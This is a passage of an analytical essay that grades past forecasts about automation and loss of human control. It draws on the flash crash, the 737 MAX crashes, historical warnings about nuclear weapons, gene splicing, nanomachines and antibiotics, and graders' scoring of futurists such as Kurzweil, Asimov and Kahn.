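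On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began to force the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the part MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The next day another crew flew the same plane, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

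The committee's investigators blamed people at least as much as software. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of the flights draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations, so readers who doubt how it divides the blame can still accept its description of what MCAS did.

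### The control scenario, clause by clause

| Clause | Flash crash | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Automation removes people almost entirely from a key activity | Partly met: a person started the sale, then a program placed the orders | Not met: pilots still flew the plane, but software worked against them |
| Technology beyond human control creates dangers | Met, briefly | Met, with 346 deaths |
| It creates dependencies | Met | Met: the design relied on MCAS to correct its handling |
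| Nobody recognises the dangers until too late | Not met | Partly met: the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, but some people at Boeing had warnings |
| People cannot reverse them | Not met | Not met for the aircraft, though nobody could undo the deaths |

The scenario's stated cause, "intelligent agents", fits neither case well. The selling program followed a fixed rule and MCAS reacted to a sensor, so people can lose control of a system that is not intelligent.

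These cases give mixed support to Fred Baker's argument that someone can always pull the plug. In the futures market, a program successfully stopped trading under conditions that people at the exchange had set in advance. On the Lion Air plane, the pilots could reach the switches on both days, but the switches saved only the first flight, when someone on board recognised the problem in time. People who design an off switch therefore also have to make sure its users know when they need it, and Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to the House report.

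The evidence for dependence is clearest in the markets. CFTC staff (2019) compared the automated share of trading in individual futures products over two successive two-year periods and found that it fell in only one product, the E-mini NASDAQ 100. It rose in the S&P 500 contract at the centre of the flash crash. Regulators adapted their rules to automation. In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), the CFTC argued that safeguards built around human judgement and speed needed re-examination. By 2020 its rules required futures exchanges to have controls that pause or halt trading, according to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020).

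That dependence need not be permanent. In at least one large market, the NASDAQ contract, the automated share of trading fell while total trading grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts. Nobody has tried to return the whole market to human traders, so nobody knows whether it could be done at an acceptable cost.

Whether the danger was recognised in time depends on whose knowledge is counted. Traders saw the flash crash as it happened but could not yet explain it. The regulators' staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later and did not complete the final account until 30 September. With the 737 MAX, some people knew about the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, and that one of its own test pilots had been through a "catastrophic"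 ten-second MCAS scenario. But before the first crash, the people who most needed the information did not have it, which is closer to what the respondents who distrusted companies had feared than to the 2006 scenario of a danger that nobody sees.

No set of cases could show whether this clause was right, because investigators can document only the dangers that somebody has noticed. The two cases are known because they went badly wrong, so they are not typical of automation and don't show how often automated systems work as intended.

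The record is firmer on reversal. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and were preparing its return in September 2020, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* (2020). Good Morning America (2020) reported that aviation authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met that month to review new pilot training. People could stop the aircraft and correct it, but not in time to prevent a second crash.

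The scenario's last element, a "J-curve" of accelerating change, has no unit of measurement, and the experts whom Vogels and colleagues interviewed disagreed on whether change had been surprisingly fast or surprisingly slow. Carr called the speed of social change stunning, while Stephen Downes was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed.

### Why both camps could claim to have been right

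Respondents who agreed in 2006 can cite a market that fell because a program sold without regard to price, and two crews who died fighting software that kept pushing their planes' noses down. Those who disagreed can cite the five-second trading pause and the grounding of the 737 MAX fleet. Both accounts are accurate, but the first relies on the clauses about danger and dependence, and the second on the clauses about recognition and reversal. Glenn Ricart's answer fits the two cases best, since he expected some unintended consequences to kill people but not to be irreversible. Sean Mead's comparison with an immune response fits the market better than the 737 MAX, because the market crash led to new safeguards, while the first 737 MAX accident did not prevent the second.

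The scenario required every clause to come true, and no documented case meets them all. As far as anyone can tell, it did not come true by 2020, so the 54% who disagreed appear to have been right. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from the vote, because 42% is the share of people who agreed, not a probability anyone stated.

Arent Greve did state a probability, about 30% for a milder version of the scenario. His score depends on whether the flash crash and the 737 MAX count as that milder version, and nobody specified in 2006 which events would count. If they do, his Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. If they don't, it is a respectable 0.09.

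## Earlier warnings: nuclear weapons, gene splicing, nanomachines and antibiotics

Kerry Kelley suggested in 2006 that worry about runaway technology helps to prevent it. If so, forecasts become harder to grade, because a warning that prevents a disaster looks just like a false alarm.

Most warnings are about what will happen if people carry on as before. Once people change course, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an alarmed expert puts the chance of a disaster at 80% if nobody acts, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. People then take measures that cut the risk by nine-tenths, to 8% on the expert's view and 0.5% on the sceptic's. If no disaster follows, an observer who began by giving each a 50% chance of being right should raise the sceptic's only to about 52%. If nobody had acted and no disaster had followed, the observer should have raised it to about 83%.

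An investigator can get better evidence by extending the trend from before the warning, running experiments on the feared mechanism, or watching what happens when people relax the safeguards. The amount of such evidence varies widely among the four well-known warnings and one famous dismissal covered here. These cases are hand-picked, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings or dismissals fail. A failure rate would require a complete list of forecasts, like those graders have compiled for some futurists.

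### Nuclear weapons

The most confident warning came from the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, his 1960 address to American scientists. He said that limiting nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, would carry some risk. But he called it certain that, without a test agreement, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He thought the loss of control would be sudden, and that accident, folly or madness could cause it.

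Snow argued that plutonium was fairly easy to make, that a dozen or more states could arm themselves in perhaps six years, and that with enough weapons in enough hands, some would eventually explode. The last step is statistically sound in the long run, but it doesn't supply a date. Snow's premises fit both a 26% and a 1% chance of an explosion each year. If the chance is the same every year, about 26% a year gives a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years, while 1% a year gives just under 10% over ten years and takes 69 years to reach even odds.

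In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. France and China did not join, and the arms race continued. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, as Snow had expected, but no nuclear weapon went off outside a test by the end of 1970, and none has since. If the 1963 treaty counts as the agreement Snow wanted, his prediction has to be set aside, because its condition was not met. If the treaty was too limited to count, his prediction was wrong, and because he stated it as a certainty, it gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

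Sixty-six quiet years do not rule out a smaller risk. If the chance were 1% a year, a run that long would still be slightly more likely than not. Accidents of the kind Snow had in mind also happened. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion.

President John F. Kennedy worded his warning more carefully, as a possibility. When a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a test ban, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Such a spread would be a gradual loss of control. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty that would need the votes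 of two-thirds of the Senate, which gave him a reason to dwell on the worst case.

After the test ban, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Those that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states, still fewer than Kennedy feared there would be by 1970. Together, the nine had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

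The trend before 1963 gives a rough idea of how much of this the treaties can explain. Three more states acquired the bomb between the first American test in 1945 and Kennedy's remark, or about one every six years.

| Year | Kennedy's fear | If the 1945–63 pace had continued | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | about 5 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | about 6 | 6, or 7 with Israel |
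| 2026 | no figure | about 15 | 9, including Israel |

(Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but analysts generally date its first ones to the late 1960s.)

Until 1975, nuclear weapons spread about as fast as they had before. Simply extending the old trend would have produced a much more accurate forecast than Kennedy's, without assuming that any treaty would work. The spread slowed only later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have contributed to that. But American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build a bomb, and we can't separate the two effects using the totals.

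The old trend may be an unfair test of Kennedy's warning, though. If Snow was right that a dozen or more states would soon be able to build bombs, the pace could have jumped, and the question is why most of those states never built any. The records of governments that abandoned efforts to build a bomb would be better evidence on this than the world total. Sweden, for instance, worked towards a bomb for years and then signed the treaty in 1968. Its decision would count in favour of the response if ministers gave up the bomb because of the treaty, but not if they had already decided that it cost too much.

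### Gene splicing

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned that gene splicing might be dangerous, but did not predict a disaster. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If an altered strain got out, its new genes might spread among people and animals with unforeseeable effects. Scientists would lose control suddenly, because nobody could recall the genes once they had spread.

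The eleven signatories gave no probability, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They accepted that worthwhile experiments would be delayed or abandoned. Several of them used the technique themselves, so they had no obvious interest in exaggerating the danger.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

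In February 1975 about 150 scientists (Time reported 134) met at Asilomar in California. The Scientist reported 25 years later that they wanted guidelines that would let gene-splicing research go ahead without undue risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines in 1976. These banned some experiments and required containment for others, with stricter measures for those that seemed more dangerous. NIH began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine work.

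No known epidemic has come from these experiments. That alone doesn't show they were safe, because the safeguards may have contained a real danger. But Berg and colleagues had also asked for research into the hazards, and NIH scientists tested the second type of experiment directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*. The bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. Relaxing the rules provided another, unplanned test. If the safeguards had been containing a common danger, accidents should have become more frequent as more laboratories did more gene splicing under looser rules, but nobody has documented such a rise.

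So the danger from ordinary gene splicing was probably small from the start. The evidence of low risk is much weaker for the most hazardous experiments, because NIH relaxed the rules first for work that looked safe.

This does not show that the moratorium was a mistake. In 1974 there was hardly any evidence either way, and the wait until Asilomar lasted about seven months. A short delay can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be slight, provided people use the time to investigate it. Paul Berg, who had led the group, was less sure. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, he called the moratorium right "in that time and place" but said he did not know what he would decide if he had to choose again.

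### Self-copying machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He pointed out that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Escaped machines that could copy themselves using common materials might consume the living world, an idea that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the same fear in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous research.

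This would be the most sudden loss of control of all, and an existential catastrophe. The doubling calculation shows what such a machine could do if someone built one and its materials never ran out, but not whether anyone will build one. Neither Drexler nor Joy gave a date or a probability for the accident itself, so their warnings about it can't be scored as forecasts.

In 2004 Drexler revised his view in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway machines, but he said nobody could build them with the tools of the day or needed to. Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with molecules. He complained that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate and distracted from more serious issues, such as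 strategic competition between countries. He may have overstated this harm, because the fear had damaged his own field.

Nobody has built a self-copying machine of this kind. The warning is unlikely to be the reason, because governments did not adopt Joy's proposal and kept funding nanotechnology research. It may have encouraged engineers to prefer other designs, but the reason Drexler gives is that those designs work better. The simplest explanation is that the technology needed to build such a machine does not exist yet, in which case the last 40 years have not tested whether people could control it.

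The revision also made the reassurance depend on what builders choose. An accident is unlikely if every builder has an easier alternative to a self-copying machine and uses it, but that would not stop someone from deliberately making one if the tools ever allowed it.

### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming ended *Penicillin*, his Nobel lecture of 11 December 1945, with a warning about the drug he had discovered. He said that penicillin was practically non-poisonous, so the danger lay in taking too little. If people could one day buy it in shops, they might take too little to kill their microbes and instead make the microbes resistant. He imagined a Mr X who treats his sore throat with too little penicillin and then infects his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works.

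He used cautious words ("may", "danger") and gave no date or number, but he was describing something that had already happened. Scientists could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory, and he said the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. Snow had no such observations to support his ten-year forecast, and the biologists of 1974 admitted that they had very few.

ReAct, which campaigns against antibiotic resistance, points out that the prediction soon came true. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococci resistant to penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimates that resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to about 4.71 million.

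Fleming was right that resistance would grow, but less accurate about the details. Mr X presumably had the streptococcus that usually causes bacterial sore throats, and it still responds to penicillin. In Barber's hospital, resistance grew mainly because already resistant strains spread from patient to patient. Proper doses help such strains too, by killing their competitors. Fleming's advice, "If you use penicillin, use enough", doesn't address the use of antibiotics by people who don't need them.

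He may have seen that danger too. Bill Frankland, a former student, told Imperial College London at the age of 106 that he had heard Fleming predict in 1936 that doctors would overuse penicillin and bacteria would become resistant. That would be a better forecast than the one in the Nobel lecture. But Frankland was recalling it more than 80 years later, and Fleming himself recalled that few people paid penicillin any attention around 1936.

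People did respond to the problem, so the warning could have helped prevent what it predicted. Many countries required prescriptions for antibiotics, the obvious way to stop people like Mr X, and chemists developed new drugs, as Fleming had hoped. Resistance spread in those countries anyway. The rules may have slowed it, and researchers could estimate roughly how much by comparing countries that enforce them with countries that don't, allowing for differences in hygiene and hospital care. The loss of control has been gradual and partial. Doctors can still treat most infections, but nobody knows how to eliminate resistance in general.

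### Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy

Confident reassurances can also be wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes this wording from The Times. Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, according to the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy (2017).

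How wrong Rutherford was depends on which account of the talk is right. In one version he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available, and in another he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. *Advent calendar #23* defends the narrower claim. Rutherford had been discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms, which was hopeless as a way of producing power. Nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, so the machine used far more energy than it released.

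On the broader version, his mistake was to judge the goal by the one method he was considering. That same day he had talked about a better one, using neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because neutrons have no charge. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, records both the "moonshine" remark and an expectation that the neutron would prove a very powerful tool for research.

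The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper and kept thinking about it as he walked around London. While crossing a street, he realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of the material would keep the reaction going by itself. He didn't know which element would do this, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

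Rutherford may not have meant what he said. *Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy in public to delay a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. That fear gave him a motive, but it doesn't prove that he acted on it. If Jenkin is right, the remark was advocacy, and it is as poor a guide to Rutherford's expectations as Kennedy's figures are to Kennedy's.

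According to Jenkin, the dismissal was also self-defeating, because it started Szilard thinking about the chain reaction that Rutherford hoped to postpone. Even so, the dismissal may not have changed when the first reactor was built. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938 without Szilard's help, and within months physicists in several countries were looking for a chain reaction.

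## Well-known futurists graded against the record

Several graders have checked long lists of predictions by futurists and science-fiction writers against what happened. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to 94%, and the scores for a single futurist, Ray Kurzweil, cover that whole range. Much of the spread comes from the graders' rules, so a score means little unless the reader knows which rules produced it.

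### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony J. Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the forecasts on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

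Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half in the other fields. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Electronic components kept getting cheaper and better for three decades, so anyone who assumed steady progress in computers and communications did well, but the same assumption failed in medicine and nuclear engineering.

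Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. He considers a milder reading, in which they gave each item perhaps a 65 to 90% chance. But they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, some with odds of up to five to one in favour (83%), and he infers that they must have rated the first 100 higher still. That inference is a little too strict, since the odds on the two lists could have overlapped, but even 65% is well above the 45% that came true. A forecaster who gave all 100 items a 90% chance would have a worse Brier score (about 0.45) than one who said 50% every time (0.25).

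It is harder to say whether 45% is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items for comparison. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also too vague to grade well, and the eight experts disagreed most on these.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that nobody can predict the distant future. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to test that objection against the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts. Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and excluded the fiction.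 They and their contractors graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from common knowledge at the time to prescient.

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports that Asimov and Clarke each got about half their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%, mostly on forecasts at least 30 years ahead. Asimov's successes were the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to see callers, study documents and read books. The report rates the three writers as neither great nor terrible at prediction, and Karnofsky (2022) reaches a similar verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

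These percentages leave out ambiguous items and near misses. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded a different set of futurists in a 2022 blog post, objects that near misses should count as misses. For a writer with ten predictions right, ten wrong and ten near misses, that would lower the score from 50% to 33%. Luu also thinks Arb's graders gave credit for statements that predicted nothing, such as Asimov's remark that computers "may well" help human creativity.

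Readers of Karnofsky's article disputed individual grades too. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had graded this as right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control of every plane, and Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous. The reader would have called it a complete miss. Spicer had a language model grade one of Asimov's articles by much the same rules as Arb in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. The model and Arb gave the same grade to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Because the grades depend so much on judgement, the difference between Heinlein's 35% and Asimov's half is suggestive at best.

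Karnofsky concludes that people should take forecasts about transformative AI seriously. The three writers were mostly guessing, while recent forecasters survey experts, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities. One reader doubted that the extra effort helps, because institutions often put it into looking respectable. Luu argues that attaching a probability at the end adds nothing to a model whose key input is a guess. Both objections concern the quality of today's AI forecasts, which Arb's study did not grade. The study does count against the claim that long-range prediction is always hopeless.

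### Kurzweil's many scores

Kurzweil, an inventor and later a director of engineering at Google, argues that technology improves exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later decades. Graders have since scored his predictions, with the following totals.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
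|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009, from the 1999 book | 94% correct or "essentially" correct |
| Kurzweil | 147, from several works | 86% correct or "essentially" correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009, from the 1999 book | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
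| Armstrong's volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019, from the 1999 book | 3 to 13% true, depending on how one combines the grades |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list | 7% true |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, spread the claim of 86% accuracy. The figure combines 115 predictions rated correct with 12 rated as off by only a year or two. Diamandis cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some borderline items added.

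The two figures can't cover the same predictions, so this is not a direct refutation. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) already quoted 127 correct out of 147, six years before about three in five of the items on Luu's list came due. Kurzweil did much worse on 2019 than on 2009. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reported that more than half of the grades were strongly negative. The choice of list therefore accounts for part of the gap. The Wikipedia list left out a clear success, Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997. It also left out some spectacular failures, such as his 2001 claim that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

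Graders can divide the same book into different numbers of predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded this as two predictions, and one volunteer reported marking the first false and the second true. That gave the forecast one out of two, although its only interesting part was wrong. Luu listed it as a single item about intelligent roads and driverless cars, which scored zero out of one.

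Strict reading can also be unfair to the forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Luu marked this wrong because both halves had to be true. Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, never became that common. But by 2019 neural networks were running speech recognition, translation and image search for huge numbers of people, which few experts in 1999 would have expected. A grader who split the sentence would give half credit, and one who also weighted predictions by difficulty might rank it among the best in the book.

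Vague wording can also make a prediction hard to grade. Kurzweil said that by 2019 deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly. Armstrong's volunteers most often graded this true, but so many graded it false that the average was near the middle of the scale. They may have agreed on the facts and differed only over how many users count as wide use. Luu graded the prediction correct but called it boring, because use of the implants kept growing at the same slow pace as in 1999.

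Easy predictions raise a score without showing foresight. One of Kurzweil's was that the world economy would still be growing in 2019. Armstrong told his volunteers not to mark predictions down for triviality, since what seems obvious in hindsight may not have seemed so at the time, and gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. This rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the resulting percentage can't support Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress if most of the successes are things that people without the theory also expected.

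Leniency about dates raises Kurzweil's score only modestly in his own grading. Without the 12 predictions that were a year or two off, it drops from 86% to 78%. Allowing ten years would make a much bigger difference. For example, Kurzweil expected translating telephones in the early 2000s. Luu thinks they were still basically hopeless in 2010, but by about 2020 people could hold a simple conversation through a translation app.

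How the grades are combined can also change the result. In Armstrong's 2019 exercise, 12% of all individual grades were "true", which Karnofsky took to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. The volunteers had skipped many items, so predictions with more graders counted for more in that figure. Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". Using the median grade gives 6, and using the most common grade gives 14.

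No independent grader came near Kurzweil's own figure of 86%. The volunteers' grades are the best guide to the 2009 predictions, because the volunteers worked from the whole set and had no reputation at stake, although by Luu's count only two people in the first group graded more than half of it. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", because most of the predictions were specific enough that even 30% correct is much better than chance. That conclusion seems fair for the 2009 predictions but too generous for the 2019 ones.

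### Knowledge of the field and the single big idea

Luu wanted to learn which methods work, so he took his futurists from an existing list on Wikipedia. Most had been too vague or had looked too far ahead for him to score. Besides Kurzweil, he gave percentage scores to the physicist Michio Kaku, who got 3% in the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon, who got 8 out of 79 (10%) in the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998). Luu graded predictions as written and excluded any that said something "may" happen.

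He found that the poor predictors applied one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil's was exponential growth, and he distorted the evidence to fit it. In making his 2001 claim about life expectancy, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide, much of it from poor countries catching up, and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, 15 years after the claim, he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. In his forecasts about computer speed, he ignored limits that chip engineers already expected and professors were teaching to undergraduates. Kaku relied on quantum physics in much the same way. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, partly because he did not consider them quantum devices.

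Dixon said software would always have bugs, which still seems true, but his reason was a bad one. He thought bugs would persist because programmers must keep rewriting software for new chips. A correct forecast based on wrong reasoning gives little ground for trusting the forecaster's next one.

By contrast, Luu's successful predictors knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own mistakes. Steve Yegge, an engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and later complained that readers had scored him too generously. In memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform to rival Windows, and saw how Microsoft might lose as a result.

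These comparisons are weaker than they look because Luu picked the successful predictors from memory, which he concedes may have introduced bias. People remember forecasters who were right, so this group was bound to do better than one taken from an encyclopedia, whatever methods its members used. Luu replies that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and was often right for the reasons he had given. That answers the objection better for Yegge than for the Microsoft executives. Steve Ballmer, who had equally good information at the same company, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

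The forecasting tasks also differed. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead in his own industry, and Luu judged the Microsoft memos on their general vision because they gave no clear dates. A fairer test would collect forecasts from everyone who ran a large software company in 1995 and grade them by the rules Luu used on Kurzweil. Luu notes that his conclusions largely match Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgment, which used very different data. That agreement makes the warning about single big ideas more credible than Luu's sample alone could.

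The most accurate predictor Luu graded was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people with unrealistic opinions. Luu notes that someone who bets this way will never predict a dramatic change until it is already very likely. Anyone who had rejected everything on Luu's list of Kurzweil's predictions would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the rise of neural networks.

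Pessimists don't appear to do better than optimists, though Luu looked at them only informally. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the death rate fell. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning helped prevent the famines, because he had said they would come "in spite of any crash programs". He later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu criticises Kurzweil for the same habit of moving dates, which makes optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally hard to learn from.

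### What becomes possible, when, and what people do with it

*Futurism's Track Record* gives Muehlhauser's impressions from reading many old predictions. He thinks futurists are fairly good at judging what will become technically feasible, as long as they respect known physics. But they often expect it too soon, and they have little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which products will sell. The 2020 review of the canvassings points to much the same pattern.

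Some of the graded predictions were right about the technology but wrong about how it would be used. Nuclear excavation was feasible, since both the United States and the Soviet Union tried it, but fallout and public opposition kept it from becoming normal practice. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that online shopping would lose its frustrations as technology improved. Luu points out that Kurzweil never considered that companies might use the technology to cut costs and leave the service as bad as before.

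Other predictions don't fit this pattern. Those of human hibernation and computers built from carbon nanotubes failed because the technology wasn't feasible. Dixon correctly forecast a change in behaviour, that people would use mobile phones wherever they had used landlines. He also underestimated how quickly digital cameras would improve, expecting them to match film by 2020 when they did so years earlier.

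Claims about feasibility also have an unfair advantage, because an undated claim that a machine is possible can be proved right but never quite proved wrong. Albright's experts could answer "Not Yet", and a generous reader can keep giving that answer indefinitely. The good record on feasibility may therefore be partly due to how people grade it. Muehlhauser offers his view as an impression, and nobody has yet tested it by grading the three kinds of claim separately on one list.

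If he is right, the loss of human control is especially hard to forecast. A gradual loss would be the hardest to forecast, because it depends almost entirely on social effects. Futurists should do somewhat better at forecasting a sudden takeover, which depends more on what machines can do.

### How many of the predictions were about control

Very few of the graded predictions concern human control. Luu graded 138 by Kurzweil and Dixon, and only two, both wrong, clearly say that people would have to give up decisions to machines. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 the law would bar people from driving on highways without computer assistance. Dixon wrote that by 2010 doctors would in effect have to accept a computer's diagnosis because overruling it would be too great a legal risk. Roughly a dozen others involve handing over tasks such as driving or shopping, or being watched by employers and governments.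 Heinlein's prediction of an electronic brain for air traffic fits this second group, though another grader might classify the predictions differently.

None of these forecasts describes a full loss of control, since a parliament could repeal a driving ban or change the rules on medical liability. Dixon's comes closest to gradual loss, because the change could happen without any doctor wanting it. Its first step did not occur, as computers in 2010 were not better than doctors at diagnosis in general. The outcome therefore gives no evidence about whether doctors would still have had a say if the computers had been better.

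Luu could not grade the larger claims about control because they were too distant. He set aside Stephen Hawking's 2001 warning that computers would leave people behind unless genetic engineering let them keep up. He also could not check the opposite claim. In 1969 the designer Jacque Fresco described a huge computer complex that would run production and transport in the 21st century, and the foreword to his book included the promise that the complex "serves but never enslaves mankind". Hit rates of 7% or 45% therefore describe forecasts about products, prices and habits, and applying them to the loss of control assumes that people forecast it about as well.

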